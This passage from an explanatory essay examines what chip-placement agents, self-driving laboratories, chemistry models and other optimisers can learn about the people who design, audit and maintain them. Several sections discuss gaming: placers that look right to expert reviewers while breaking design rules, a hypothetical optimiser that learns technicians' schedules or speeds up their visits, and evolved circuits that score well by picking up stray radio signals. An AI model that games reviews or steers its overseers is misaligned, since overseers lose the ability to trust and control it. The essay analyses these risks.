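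Goldie and Mirhoseini have since left Google and founded a chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026), the company raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation less than two months after launching. Latham & Watkins (2026), its law firm, lists Nvidia's venture-capital arm among the investors.

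### What AlphaChip could learn about people

The netlist comes from a human design team and its software, and it reflects how the team organised the circuit. For example, components that engineers designed as one unit often have many connections to each other, and AlphaChip can use these connections to place those components close together. The connections are only a trace of the people who designed the circuit, and AlphaChip would use them the same way if a language model had designed it.

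Slides by Goldie and Mirhoseini also list the netlist's name among the inputs to the network that predicts wirelength and congestion. The name could in principle help the network recognise a family of designs by the same team, but this would be useful only if the team's circuits shared something that the netlists did not show.

Engineers' judgement could also reach the agent through a rough layout from an earlier design step, if they drew that layout by hand. Before AlphaChip starts, the software that prepares the netlist can use the rough layout to group the standard cells. In their 2023 tests, Cheng and colleagues found that this shortened the final wires by up to 10 per cent, which suggested that information from the layout was reaching the agent. But Goldie and colleagues saw no loss of quality when they removed the rough layout in a test on a TPU block, and Cheng and colleagues got similar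 results without it in their 2025 tests. The rough layout came from software in any case.

The experts whose layouts were the baselines had no part in AlphaChip's training, so a resemblance to their work doesn't show that AlphaChip learned from them. On an unfamiliar processor, the pre-trained agent put the standard cells in the middle and the macros around them, which Mirhoseini and colleagues say matches experts' intuitions. The agent had learned from the proxy that this arrangement works, much as the experts presumably had from their own designs.

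AlphaChip also gains nothing from predicting what engineers will do, because its reward is calculated before any engineer looks at the layout and does not change if an engineer later rejects the layout. The TPU team's slow acceptance could still have influenced which versions of AlphaChip its developers kept, but this is the weaker kind of selection that Kumar and Garrabrant described.

### Placers that learn from experts' layouts

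Other placers receive more human judgement. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) describes MaskRegulate, whose inputs and reward favour regular layouts, and ChiPFormer, which learns offline from existing placements. MaskRegulate's designers hand-coded an expert preference for placing macros near the edges. What ChiPFormer can learn about people depends on whether people or programs made the placements it learns from.

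Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, tried to learn the reward itself from experts. They argue that much of what experts know, such as how to avoid awkward notches and wasted gaps between macros, is hard to write down, but that finished expert layouts are readily available. For each of two designs, they obtained 50 layouts made with the help of a human expert. A finished layout does not show the order in which the expert placed the macros, so they assumed one and treated the layout as a series of choices, one for each macro.

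One version of their system learns from preferences. It pairs the expert's position for a macro with a random legal position and trains a reward model r to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

log σ(r(expert) − r(random)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the expert's position scores 2 points more than the random one, σ is 0.88, so the model gives the expert's position an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. Chen and colleagues assumed that experts prefer their own choice to any other; no expert compared the two positions. A second version learns from demonstrations, by searching for a reward that is higher for the expert's whole series of choices than for those of other policies. In both versions, an agent then practises placing macros to earn the learned reward.

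For comparison, they used MaskPlace, which Lai, Mu and Luo (2022) designed and which has the same policy network. Its reward is based only on computed wirelength. Chen and colleagues measured how often each reward gave the expert's position a higher score than a sample of other legal positions:

| Design | Random model | MaskPlace | Demonstrations | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ariane133 (used in training) | 2% | 54% | 77% | 99% |
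| superblue1 (used in training) | 4% | 12% | 78% | 100% |
| ariane136 (new but similar) | 7% | 45% | 64% | 99% |
| superblue18 (new and different) | 9% | 14% | 38% | 9% |

MaskPlace picks the expert's position about half the time on the two Ariane designs without having seen any expert's work, because it favours short wires, as experts do. The two learned rewards agree with experts considerably more often on the designs used in training, which makes them behavioural models of those experts. On superblue18, however, the preference model does no better than a random model, which suggests that it had mostly memorised where macros go in one kind of design. The demonstration model seems to have learned something more general about how experts work. Neither model represents why an expert chose a position, and the finished layouts contain little information about those reasons.

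Learning from experts improved the layouts. Across seven new designs, the final wires were on average 9 per cent shorter than MaskPlace's with the demonstration version and 4 per cent shorter with the preference version. Wirelength alone doesn't reflect everything experts know. On ariane133, MaskPlace's wires were shorter than the experts' (7.21 metres against 7.71), but its total lateness was 36 per cent greater.

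Training on expert layouts also makes expert review a less independent audit, in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, because a placer trained to choose experts' positions may produce layouts that look right whether or not they are good. MaskPlace's training did not reward layouts for looking right. On ariane133, the preference model agreed with the experts 99 per cent of the time, but the placer trained on it produced a layout with 59 violations of the manufacturer's design rules, compared with 17 in the experts' layout and 20 in MaskPlace's. Software found these violations by checking the layouts against the rules. Such checks remain independent as long as the placer is rewarded only for resembling experts.

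## What reaches a self-driving laboratory from people?

A chip-layout agent can practise hundreds of thousands of times because a program scores each attempt. Chemists have no program that reliably predicts whether a mixture of powders will turn into the material they want, so a self-driving laboratory has to make and measure each sample. A few hundred samples take a week or more. Laboratories therefore choose each experiment using statistics, which contain almost nothing about people. Some also start from chemists' published recipes, which show what chemists usually do.

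### Propose, run, measure, update

In a self-driving laboratory, software proposes an experiment, robots run it, instruments measure the result, and the software updates its predictions before proposing the next one. *ChemOS*, a paper on software for running such laboratories, contrasts this loop with combinatorial chemistry, in which chemists design the whole series of experiments before the first one starts. People still set the loop's goals in advance, such as a higher yield or a shorter reaction.

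A common way to choose the next experiment is Bayesian optimisation. For every recipe it might try, the software keeps a predicted yield μ and a standard deviation σ, which expresses how uncertain the prediction is. One simple rule gives each recipe the score μ + 2σ and tries the recipe with the highest score:

| Recipe | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 | 64 |
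| B | 55 | 10 | 75 |
| C | 40 | 5 | 50 |

The optimiser tries B, although it expects A to do better, because B's yield could turn out to be much higher than A's.

Suppose B's measured yield is 50, with a standard error of 5. The software averages the old prediction and the new measurement, weighting each by one over its squared uncertainty. The weights are 0.01 and 0.04, so the new prediction is (0.01 × 55 + 0.04 × 50) / 0.05 = 51, with an uncertainty of about 4.5. B's score falls to about 60, and the optimiser tries A next. The software also uses B's result to update its predictions for similar recipes that it hasn't tried. If it expects the yields of B and C to have a correlation of 0.5, its prediction for C falls from 40 to 39.

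Nothing in this step refers to people. Someone did choose to multiply the uncertainty by 2, and with any number below 0.625 the optimiser would have started with A, but it receives only the number. People enter the laboratory at other points:

- They choose the search space, meaning the ingredients and settings that the optimiser may vary.
- They wrote the papers from which some laboratories learn their first recipes.
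- They designed the instruments, often for use by human hands.
- As technicians, they refill, clean and repair the equipment.
- They decide what counts as success and sometimes check whether the software judged it correctly.

### A robot among laboratory benches

Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020), in *A mobile robotic chemist*, used a robot arm on a wheeled base to carry samples between instruments in a laboratory at the University of Liverpool. They wanted better photocatalyst mixtures for releasing hydrogen from water using light. The search space had ten variables, which would give almost ten million combinations even if each could take only five values. A Bayesian optimiser chose the experiments in batches. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures about six times as active as the ones it started with.

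Burger and colleagues also tested the best mixture by hand under simulated sunlight. It released hydrogen 5.6 times as fast as the starting mixture, compared with 6.3 times in the robot's own tests, so the improvement did not depend much on the robot's lamps. To check whether the optimiser had been lucky, they fitted a model to the results and ran 100 virtual searches on it from different starting points. The searches needed 161 experiments on average to find a mixture within 5 per cent of the best. But the model may well be smoother than real chemistry, which would make the virtual searches too easy.

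Before the main search began, people chose the catalyst, a polymer called P10, and the ingredients that the robot could add to it. They also chose to measure success by the amount of hydrogen produced. The robot had already screened a list of substances that the reaction could use up as it released hydrogen. Most produced little or none, but the amino acid L-cysteine did fairly well, and the team built the search around it. The ingredients also included three dyes, presumably because somebody thought they might help the mixture absorb light. The measurements were enough to reject the dyes, and the best mixture contained only P10, L-cysteine, sodium hydroxide and sodium disilicate in water.

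The instruments had been designed for people. The one that measured hydrogen had software that other programs could not control directly, so the team used a program that imitated mouse clicks and key presses. The robot also had to press a physical button on the machine. The designers' assumptions about who would use the instrument thus shaped the robot's programmed movements, but the optimiser received only the composition of each mixture and the hydrogen it produced.

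Operators sometimes worked in the same area as the robot. It slowed down when its laser scanners detected anything unexpected within 45 centimetres, whether a person or a chair, and stopped if the obstacle came within 30 centimetres at low speed. People standing nearby could also disturb the laser map that it used to find its way. The optimiser used none of this information in its search, so a person could affect the choice of experiments only by affecting the samples.

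### Where A-Lab gets its recipes

Published chemistry has a much larger role in A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab mixes powders, heats them in a furnace and uses X-rays to identify the product. A chemist's choice of starting powders, called precursors, matters a great deal because the wrong set can form a stable by-product and react no further.

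The researchers chose A-Lab's targets by filtering a database of computed materials for compounds that were predicted to be stable but were missing from the main database of experimentally known crystal structures. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, along with sulphides and other materials that would be difficult to handle. They also removed compositions found in a large collection of published recipes, which left 432 candidates. Of these, 146 were expected to be stable in air, and the researchers picked 57 for which precursors were readily available. A-Lab therefore searched only a part of chemistry that suited its equipment and its owners' stock of powders.

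For each target, A-Lab started with up to five recipes based on a collection of 33,343 procedures from 24,304 publications. The first recipe used the most common precursors in the collection. For the others, a model represented the target and each known material as lists of numbers, which it compared to find the materials most similar to the target. A-Lab then took the precursors that chemists had used for those materials. If an element was still missing, another model predicted which precursor to add. A separate model, also trained on published procedures, proposed the temperature.

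These components form a narrow behavioural model of chemists. They predict which powders chemists would mix and how hot they would make the furnace. They don't represent the reasons for these choices, so they can't distinguish a precursor that chemists chose because it reacts well from one they chose because it was on the shelf. A-Lab's developers deliberately included this knowledge in the system.

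If no published recipe gave a yield above 50 per cent, A-Lab switched to active learning, in which earlier results determine the next experiment. Its algorithm assumes that solids usually react two at a time. It records which pairs reacted and looks for precursors that avoid intermediate products with little energy left to drive the final reaction. For a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, the early recipes formed two intermediates that left only 8 millielectronvolts per atom to drive that reaction. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate that left 77, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent.

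The corrected version of the paper reports 36 successes among the 57 targets after 17 days. Recipes from models trained on the literature produced 30 of them. Active learning improved the yield for nine targets, including six for which those recipes had produced nothing. Only 30 per cent of the 353 recipes that A-Lab tested made their target, so imitating chemists was unreliable, but it still accounted for most of the successes.

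Chemists' habits also limited the active learning. A-Lab's algorithm started 300 °C below the temperature predicted from published recipes and rose in steps of 100 °C, stopping at the prediction. For 11 of the 17 targets that A-Lab clearly failed to make, the reactions were too slow, and more heat might have helped. The researchers later made two more targets by regrinding some of the failed samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures, but they did not test how much each step contributed.

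### Did A-Lab make what it claimed?

The original paper reported that A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets, or 43 with human help. Within days, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected that the X-ray evidence did not support this, as VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported. He and his colleagues then went through all 43 materials and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that none of them was new.

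X-rays scatter from a crystal at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, which gives a pattern of peaks. To identify a sample by Rietveld refinement, crystallographers propose a structure, calculate its pattern and adjust the structure until the calculated peaks fit the measured ones. A-Lab automated this with a neural network that predicted which compounds were present and a reinforcement-learning agent that selected which features of the structure to adjust. The agent's objective was to minimize the difference between the calculated and measured patterns.

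Leeman and colleagues looked most closely at 36 materials that the original paper had classed as full successes. (The corrected total is also 36, but the two lists are different.) They found problems with 35 of them, and some had more than one:

| Problem | Materials affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the data very badly | 18 |
| The researchers had replaced the predicted structure with another one | 8 |
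| Nothing showed that the atoms were in the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was already in the database of known structures | 3 |

A crystal containing magnesium and nickel is ordered if each metal occupies its own regular positions, and disordered if the two are mixed at random over the same positions. The database that supplied A-Lab's targets contained only ordered structures, because the calculations behind it cannot represent a position that is part magnesium and part nickel. Many of the targets were therefore ordered versions of disordered materials that chemists already knew.

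One example is the target Mg₃NiO₄. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same crystal structure and mix in any proportion. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In a random mixture, the width changes roughly in proportion to the composition. The sample measured 4.203 ångströms, so about (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) = 26 per cent of its metal atoms should be nickel, almost exactly the 25 per cent in the recipe. The sample also lacked the extra peaks that an ordered crystal would produce, so it was very probably the ordinary mixture, which chemists have studied for years. Five other targets were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment known in ancient Egypt.

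Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they say their own fits could be improved. These limitations matter for individual samples but have little effect on the argument about order, which depends on whether anyone had evidence to rule out the known material.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, replied in December 2023 with more data and argued that it showed A-Lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better. According to Chemistry World, he wrote that "it was our objective to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve".

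In *Author Correction*, published in the journal in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) explain that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Through it, a small amount of chemists' earlier work had reached a system that was supposed to work without that information.

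The correction largely concedes the point about novelty. The two sides disagree about identification partly because they define success differently. The corrected paper counts a disordered version of a target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues asked whether A-Lab had made the ordered material predicted in the database. A-Lab probably did make most of the compositions it aimed for, but no one has shown that it discovered a material. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review, still repeats the original claim of 41 new compounds from 58 targets, and a model trained on such papers could learn that claim along with the chemistry.

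The dispute also bears on Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits. Outsiders found A-Lab's mistakes fairly quickly, and Palgrave told VentureBeat that some of its models were "utterly, completely different" from the data. Their review was independent because nobody had trained A-Lab to satisfy crystallographers. But the refinement agent did learn to improve the fit, which is one thing crystallographers check, and a good fit can't distinguish two structures with nearly identical patterns.

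### How often people step in

The word "autonomous" can describe laboratories that need very different amounts of help. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, propose four grades of autonomy:

- In a piecewise system, a person carries data from the instruments to the algorithm and the algorithm's choices back to the instruments.
- In a semi-closed loop, the two communicate directly, but a person still has to do some of the work, such as taking a measurement or resetting the equipment.
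- A closed loop runs, measures and chooses experiments without human help.
- A self-motivated system would also set its own scientific goals.

They knew of no laboratory that had reached the last grade. In every existing one, then, a person still decides what to look for.

Volk and Abolhasani also want researchers to report how long a laboratory can run with and without assistance. In their own droplet reactor, one ingredient decayed within two days, so somebody had to keep preparing a fresh supply. With those refills, the system could run for up to a month without stopping or being cleaned. Its demonstrated lifetime was two days unassisted and up to a month assisted. Reporting only the assisted figure would leave out about 15 visits from a technician.

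The mobile robotic chemist and A-Lab both ran closed loops, but people supported them in several ways:

| Task | Mobile robotic chemist | A-Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Refilling | Operators reload it every few days, after a text message warns that stocks are low | Staff load powders, vials and crucibles before a campaign and top up powders when necessary |
| Cleaning | Not reported | Staff clean the X-ray sample holders when the supply runs out |
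| Repair | About one error per 200 samples by July 2019 | An average exception rate of 3.9 per cent over 18 months |
| Interpretation | Software measures the hydrogen; people retested the best mixture | Software identifies the product; people later rechecked every claimed success |

The repair figures are not directly comparable, because Burger and colleagues counted errors per sample, whereas Szymanski and colleagues averaged exceptions across all of A-Lab's stations. At one error per 200 samples, a search of 688 samples would have three or four errors. Operators in Liverpool watched the system through eight cameras and could often restart it remotely. They also learned to reject misshapen vials before loading them. Neither team published how often people visited.

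Volk and Abolhasani surveyed 17 studies of self-driving laboratories and found that about two thirds did not compare their algorithm with any alternative. Seventy-one per cent gave no data on how precisely the equipment could repeat an experiment. Without this information, it is difficult to tell how much of a laboratory's success came from its algorithm and how much came from the people who chose a promising search space and kept the machines working.

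### Could an optimiser notice the technicians?

A technician's visits could show up in the measurements. Suppose an ingredient like the one in the droplet reactor lowers every recipe's yield by 10 points by the time somebody replaces it. A recipe that yields 60 with fresh stock would yield 50 with old stock. If the optimiser tested that recipe just before a refill, and one that yields 55 with fresh stock just after, it would rank the worse recipe higher.

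Telling the optimiser how many hours have passed since the last refill would let it correct for the decay, but would also give it a record of when technicians work, including the weekends they take off. The cooling plant's heat meter involved the same trade-off. Burger and colleagues avoided it by putting two control samples with a fixed composition into every batch of 16. If the stock had deteriorated, the controls would have shown it without any record of the technicians' work.

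An optimiser that picks only the next batch has little use for a technician's timetable. A system that planned several days ahead could save its most delicate experiments for the hours after a refill, and to do that well it would need to predict when the technician would come. It might even be able to influence the timing. The Liverpool software texted an operator when empty vials ran low, so a system that used vials faster would bring the operator sooner. Burger and colleagues' optimiser had no incentive to do this, because it was searching for mixtures that produced more hydrogen and gained nothing from a visit.

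Reinforcement learning guided decisions in the droplet reactor's multi-step chemical process, but learning a technician's habits would be worthwhile only if a single plan spanned several refills.

Other laboratories search over similar sets of numbers. According to *Accelerated Emergence*, one called LineOne can make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as organic solar cells, in a working day. The same group later built SPINBOT, which explored ten settings for making solar cells from perovskites, a family of crystals that absorb light well. Its cells converted more than 23 per cent of the light reaching them into electricity. A search over ten settings doesn't require a language model, and its measure of success can be a meter reading. By contrast, the version of A-Lab in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) uses a language-model agent to help design experiments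 on materials that air would spoil.

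## Can a model recover people from the things and records they made?

A-Lab's first recipes came from chemists' papers, and some plasma controllers learned from shots that physicists had chosen to run. Such records contain traces of the people who made them, and so do other things people make, such as molecules and rooms. Researchers have tried to infer things about people from these traces, mostly in chemistry, where databases list both what somebody made and who published it. Nearly all of the resulting models are trained to make predictions from human-made records. They show what information about people is available to an agent in a plant or laboratory, but they don't show what such an agent has learned.

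### Recognising a research group from a molecule

In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) recall a meeting where an experienced chemist glanced at some compounds and recognised one as typical of the chemist Stuart Schreiber. They wondered whether a program could do the same, and whether programs that predict the effects of drugs might rely on this ability.

Their data came from ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their measured effects on proteins. They linked each molecule to the authors named on the paper that reported it, and kept the 1,815 authors with more than 30 papers and more than 600 molecules. Many authors never made a molecule themselves, so each name stands for a research group rather than a person. Each name is a surname and initials, so one such as "liu w" may also cover several people.

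For each molecule, the program received only a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 ones and zeros that records which small arrangements of atoms the molecule contains. It then assigned a probability to each of the 1,815 authors. To stop it from relying on near-copies, Blevins and Quigley split the data by scaffold, the framework of rings at a molecule's core, so that no scaffold appeared in both training and testing.

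The program's first choice was one of the paper's authors 27 per cent of the time, and its top five included one 60 per cent of the time. A dummy model that used only how often each author appeared in the data scored 0.03 and 0.15 per cent. Accepting any of a paper's authors makes the task easier, but can't explain such a large gap. Some groups are much easier to recognise than others. The program correctly named Carrie Haskell-Luevano, whose group makes unusual ring-shaped molecules from modified amino acids, for 75.5 per cent of her test molecules, but it was right about 4 per cent of the time for "liu w".

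This classifier is a narrow behavioural model that captures which structures each group tends to make, but not why. Blevins and Quigley included the authors' names in its training data, so it did not learn on its own that people made the molecules.

### Does the model rely on chemists or on chemistry?

Blevins and Quigley next tried to predict whether a molecule is active against a particular protein. They counted a molecule as active if it worked at one micromole per litre or less, as roughly a quarter of the examples did. One of their models received the 1,815 author probabilities and a label for the protein, but not the molecule's fingerprint.

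They scored the models mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen active example a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive one. Suppose a model gives two active molecules scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three inactive ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The active molecule scores higher in five of the six possible active-inactive pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

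| Information given to the model | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guesses) | 0.500 | 0.249 |
| Protein label, molecular weight | 0.517 | 0.288 |
| Protein label, author probabilities | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Protein label, fingerprint | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Protein label, fingerprint, author probabilities | 0.658 | 0.415 |

Neither model was very good, but the author probabilities were almost as useful as the fingerprint. The fingerprint's AUROC was 0.004 higher, which means very little because the AUROC had a standard deviation of about 0.065 across five splits of the data. The fingerprint had a slightly larger lead in average precision, which depends more on the molecules at the top of the ranking.

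Blevins and Quigley conclude that a model can predict a molecule's activity largely by inferring which chemists made it and which proteins they tend to work on. They compare this with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small, unconscious movements by the people questioning it.

Their experiment doesn't quite support this conclusion. The classifier calculates the author probabilities from the molecule's fingerprint, so the probabilities also describe the molecule. The activity model could therefore treat a resemblance to one group's molecules as information about the molecule's atoms, and learn nothing about what that group was trying to do.

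Blevins and Quigley's check shows that this is a serious possibility. They trained a simple model to predict individual bits of a shorter version of the fingerprint from the author probabilities. The median AUROC was around 0.9, so the probabilities retained much of the molecular structure that the activity model was not supposed to receive. Blevins and Quigley take this as evidence that chemists' styles and molecular structure are closely entangled in the database. They are probably right, but this makes it hard to tell which of the two the activity model used.

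A better control would sort the molecules into 1,815 groups by structure alone, ignoring their authors, and give the activity model the probabilities of those groups. If the AUROC were still about 0.65, the result could be explained without reference to chemists. Blevins and Quigley report no such control. They recommend testing on molecules from authors absent from the training data, but did not do so. They also split the data afresh for the activity tests, so some of the test molecules were probably used to train the author classifier, which would make their author probabilities more accurate than those for new molecules.

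Their first experiment is therefore much stronger than their second. Molecules carry recognisable signs of the groups that made them, and an activity model could use these signs. It is still unclear whether ordinary activity models do so, and even if they do, they may be using only a trace. Blevins and Quigley have released their code and data, but there seems to be no published replication or reply as of October 2026.

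### Habits in the choice of reagents

The traces a research group leaves in its molecules could reflect good chemical judgement. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) tested whether chemists' choices also reflect habit. They studied crystals of metal oxides that grow around amines, a family of nitrogen-containing organic molecules. The main database of crystal structures contained 5,010 of these materials, made with 415 amines. The 70 most popular amines, 17 per cent of the total, appeared in 79 per cent of the structures.

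Jia and colleagues found no sign that the popular amines work better than the others. They tested 55 amines, of which 27 were popular and 28 were rare in the database or absent from it. All were easy to buy, and the popular ones were not significantly cheaper. The researchers planned ten reactions with each amine, choosing the acidity and the quantity of amine at random, and carried out 548 in all. At least one good crystal formed with 17 of the 27 popular amines (63 per cent) and 21 of the 28 others (75 per cent), a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

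The laboratory's own notebooks showed similar habits. Over three years, three students had recorded 557 attempts to make vanadium borate crystals. Nearly all were at pH 8, the value in an earlier published recipe. The random experiments showed that the crystals could form over a much wider pH range.

Jia and colleagues then trained models to predict whether a reaction would produce a good crystal. One set of models learned from 467 reactions that people had chosen and the other from 370 random reactions, with the same 37 amines in both sets. The test consisted of 110 new random reactions with 11 other amines:

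| Training data | Accuracy | AUROC | Share of successful reactions it predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | 69% | 0.64 | 46% |
| Random | 79% | 0.80 | 85% |

Only 41 of the 110 test reactions succeeded, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right 63 per cent of the time. The model trained on people's choices was not much better than that. The two models disagreed about 23 reactions. The one trained on people's choices predicted that all 23 would fail, and it was wrong about 16 of them.

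The comparison somewhat favoured the random data, because the researchers generated the test reactions in the same way. The random choices also clustered around published recipes, so they did not entirely remove chemists' influence. In a later test, the model trained on people's choices did slightly better for two amines, succeeding in 16 of 20 reactions against 12 of 20 for the model trained on random data. But it suggested no reactions of its own for six other amines, while the model trained on random data found at least one that worked for each. The main result fits Lazic and colleagues' finding that random adjustments were more useful than old records for training a cooling controller.

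The model trained on chemists' choices had picked up traces of their habits. It was trained to predict crystals, and nothing suggests that it represented anyone's reasons for choosing pH 8. Jia and colleagues could not identify those reasons either. They note that chemists might favour symmetrical molecules because they find them attractive or because such molecules are easier to remember, and that either explanation would produce similarly skewed records. A system that had only those records would struggle to infer the chemists' reasons from their behaviour.

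### Predicting what chemists do and what works

Other models do predict chemists' choices, because researchers train them to. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022) studied the Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a common reaction that uses palladium to join two fragments of a molecule. They collected more than 10,000 published examples and trained neural networks to predict which solvent and base (a substance that helps the reaction along) chemists had used for each pair of starting materials.

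Beker and colleagues compared their networks with a rule that always guesses the most popular choice. The rule was right about the base 77 per cent of the time, and the best of their basic networks 81 per cent. With solvents divided into six classes, the figures were 30 and 52 per cent. They conclude that machine learning did not do significantly better than popularity. This is fair for bases but understates the result for solvents, where the network had learned something about how chemists match solvents to starting materials.

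But a model that predicts chemists' choices may not predict which conditions work best. Beker and colleagues found 316 pairs of published reactions that had the same starting materials but different conditions, with yields more than 10 per cent apart. They tested whether three models from earlier work could pick the higher-yielding reaction in each pair. The models were right 35, 47 and 51 per cent of the time, and choosing the more popular conditions was right 44 per cent of the time, so none of these methods clearly beat chance.

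Networks that Beker and colleagues trained to predict yields also did poorly. The best had an average error of 15.6 percentage points, compared with 16.3 for predicting the average yield of 77 per cent for every reaction. The networks predicted a difference of only 5 to 10 points between the best and worst conditions for a reaction, while the difference in experiments was 20 to 30.

Beker and colleagues suggest that chemists often look up a reaction and copy the conditions reported most often, or use whichever solvent is already on the shelf. Published papers also contain few failures from which a model could learn what to avoid. Like the models that supply A-Lab's recipes, a network trained on these papers models chemists' behaviour without representing their reasons.

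As a remedy, Beker and colleagues propose having robots repeat reactions under many different conditions. Several of them worked on Angello, Rathore and colleagues' *Closed-loop optimization of general reaction conditions for heteroaryl Suzuki-Miyaura coupling* (2022), which alternated between experiments and predictions to search for conditions that suit many versions of the same reaction. Automated laboratories may therefore gradually reduce the influence of chemists' habits on the chemical record, though people still choose the search space.

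### Inferring wishes from an unbroken vase

A chemical database records decisions, but Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tried to infer what a person wants solely from the state in which the person left a room. In their example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break a vase in its path. The vase is still intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, so the robot can infer that she took care to avoid it.

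The robot considers many possible versions of Alice, each with different wishes. For each version, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have left the room as it is now:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), over all pasts that end in s₀

Here s₀ is the present state of the room, and θ is a list of weights that measure how much Alice likes or dislikes each feature, such as a broken vase. The robot looks for the weights that make the present state most probable, while also considering how plausible they seemed beforehand. It assumes that Alice is noisily rational, meaning she usually picks the better action when the difference matters a lot to her and acts almost at random when it matters little.

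Suppose the robot first thinks Alice is equally likely to care about the vase or be indifferent to it. If she were indifferent, she would have a 50 per cent chance of breaking it on each walk. If she cared, the chance would be 5 per cent. If the vase is intact after one walk, the probability that she cares rises from 50 per cent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 66 per cent. If it is still intact after ten walks, the probability is 99.8 per cent. The robot learns almost nothing from the condition of the carpet, because walking on it leaves no mark.

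Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated rooms divided into squares. The robot avoided the vase. It also inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples, and went on to pick more. In another room, a toy train was running and one of its two spare batteries was gone. The robot could hardly tell a wish to keep the train running from a dislike of batteries, but either one led it to put the remaining battery in the train.

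The method failed in one test, where the vase stood far from any route that Alice would reasonably have taken. Its survival was therefore no evidence of her wishes, and the robot broke the vase. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because she might have had to walk round it. A similar problem would arise in a chemical plant, where a valve that operators left alone is some evidence of what they want only if they had good reason to adjust it.

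The method relies on several demanding assumptions. The robot needs an accurate model of how the room works, because otherwise it can't distinguish what people did from what natural processes did. The researchers must list the features Alice might care about and estimate how long she has been acting. If the robot's model assumes she has had 100 chances to pick apples and there are only two in the basket, it will infer that she doesn't care much for apples. Shah and colleagues call some of these assumptions unrealistic, and present their work as a first demonstration of the idea.

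*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of the room as a choice people made. But people make mistakes. An operator who keeps a server room at 19 °C may want it that cold, or may wrongly believe that the thermometer reads low. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a method that infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together from a person's actions. It found that a few actions often don't identify a single set of preferences, and one temperature setting would presumably be even less informative.

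Shah and colleagues' robot has a model of minds, though a very simple one, because it represents what Alice wants. Its designers built in the assumption that someone with preferences had been in the room, so the robot only had to infer what those preferences were. A cooling controller trained to save energy starts without that assumption, so it could learn that a valve is usually half open without representing the person who left it that way.

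### A circuit that picked up radio signals

Hardware can also respond to people in ways its designers never planned. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to make an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. A computer produced circuit designs, tested each one on the real board and combined the best into new ones. This is an evolutionary algorithm rather than reinforcement learning, but both work by trial and error towards a higher score.

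The score rewarded a steady output near 25,000 cycles a second. Early trials that rewarded only oscillation had failed, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. They seemed to be amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough to pass a test lasting two thousandths of a second.

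Other circuits depended on their surroundings in different ways. Some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was connected, because it gave the current a path to earth. Others stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In many circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when a person's hand came close and stayed high until the hand moved away or the person was earthed.

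The radio signals and the soldering iron were leaks, but they were at most traces of the people who had switched on the equipment. The example of the hand shows that a circuit could respond directly to a person's presence, but this was a side effect that did not raise the circuit's score. Nothing in these experiments amounts to a model of human behaviour, let alone of human minds.

Bird and Layzell argue that this could hardly have happened in a simulation, because programmers have to decide in advance which influences to include. A plasma controller trained in a physics simulator cannot learn to use a soldering iron that is missing from the simulator, but an agent that learns on real equipment might. Unlike these circuits, which could turn their own wiring into a new sensor, a cooling controller usually has a fixed list of readings. But one of those readings may respond to more than its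 name suggests. For example, the reading from a thermometer near a door may also change when somebody comes in.

### What an agent would have to learn for itself

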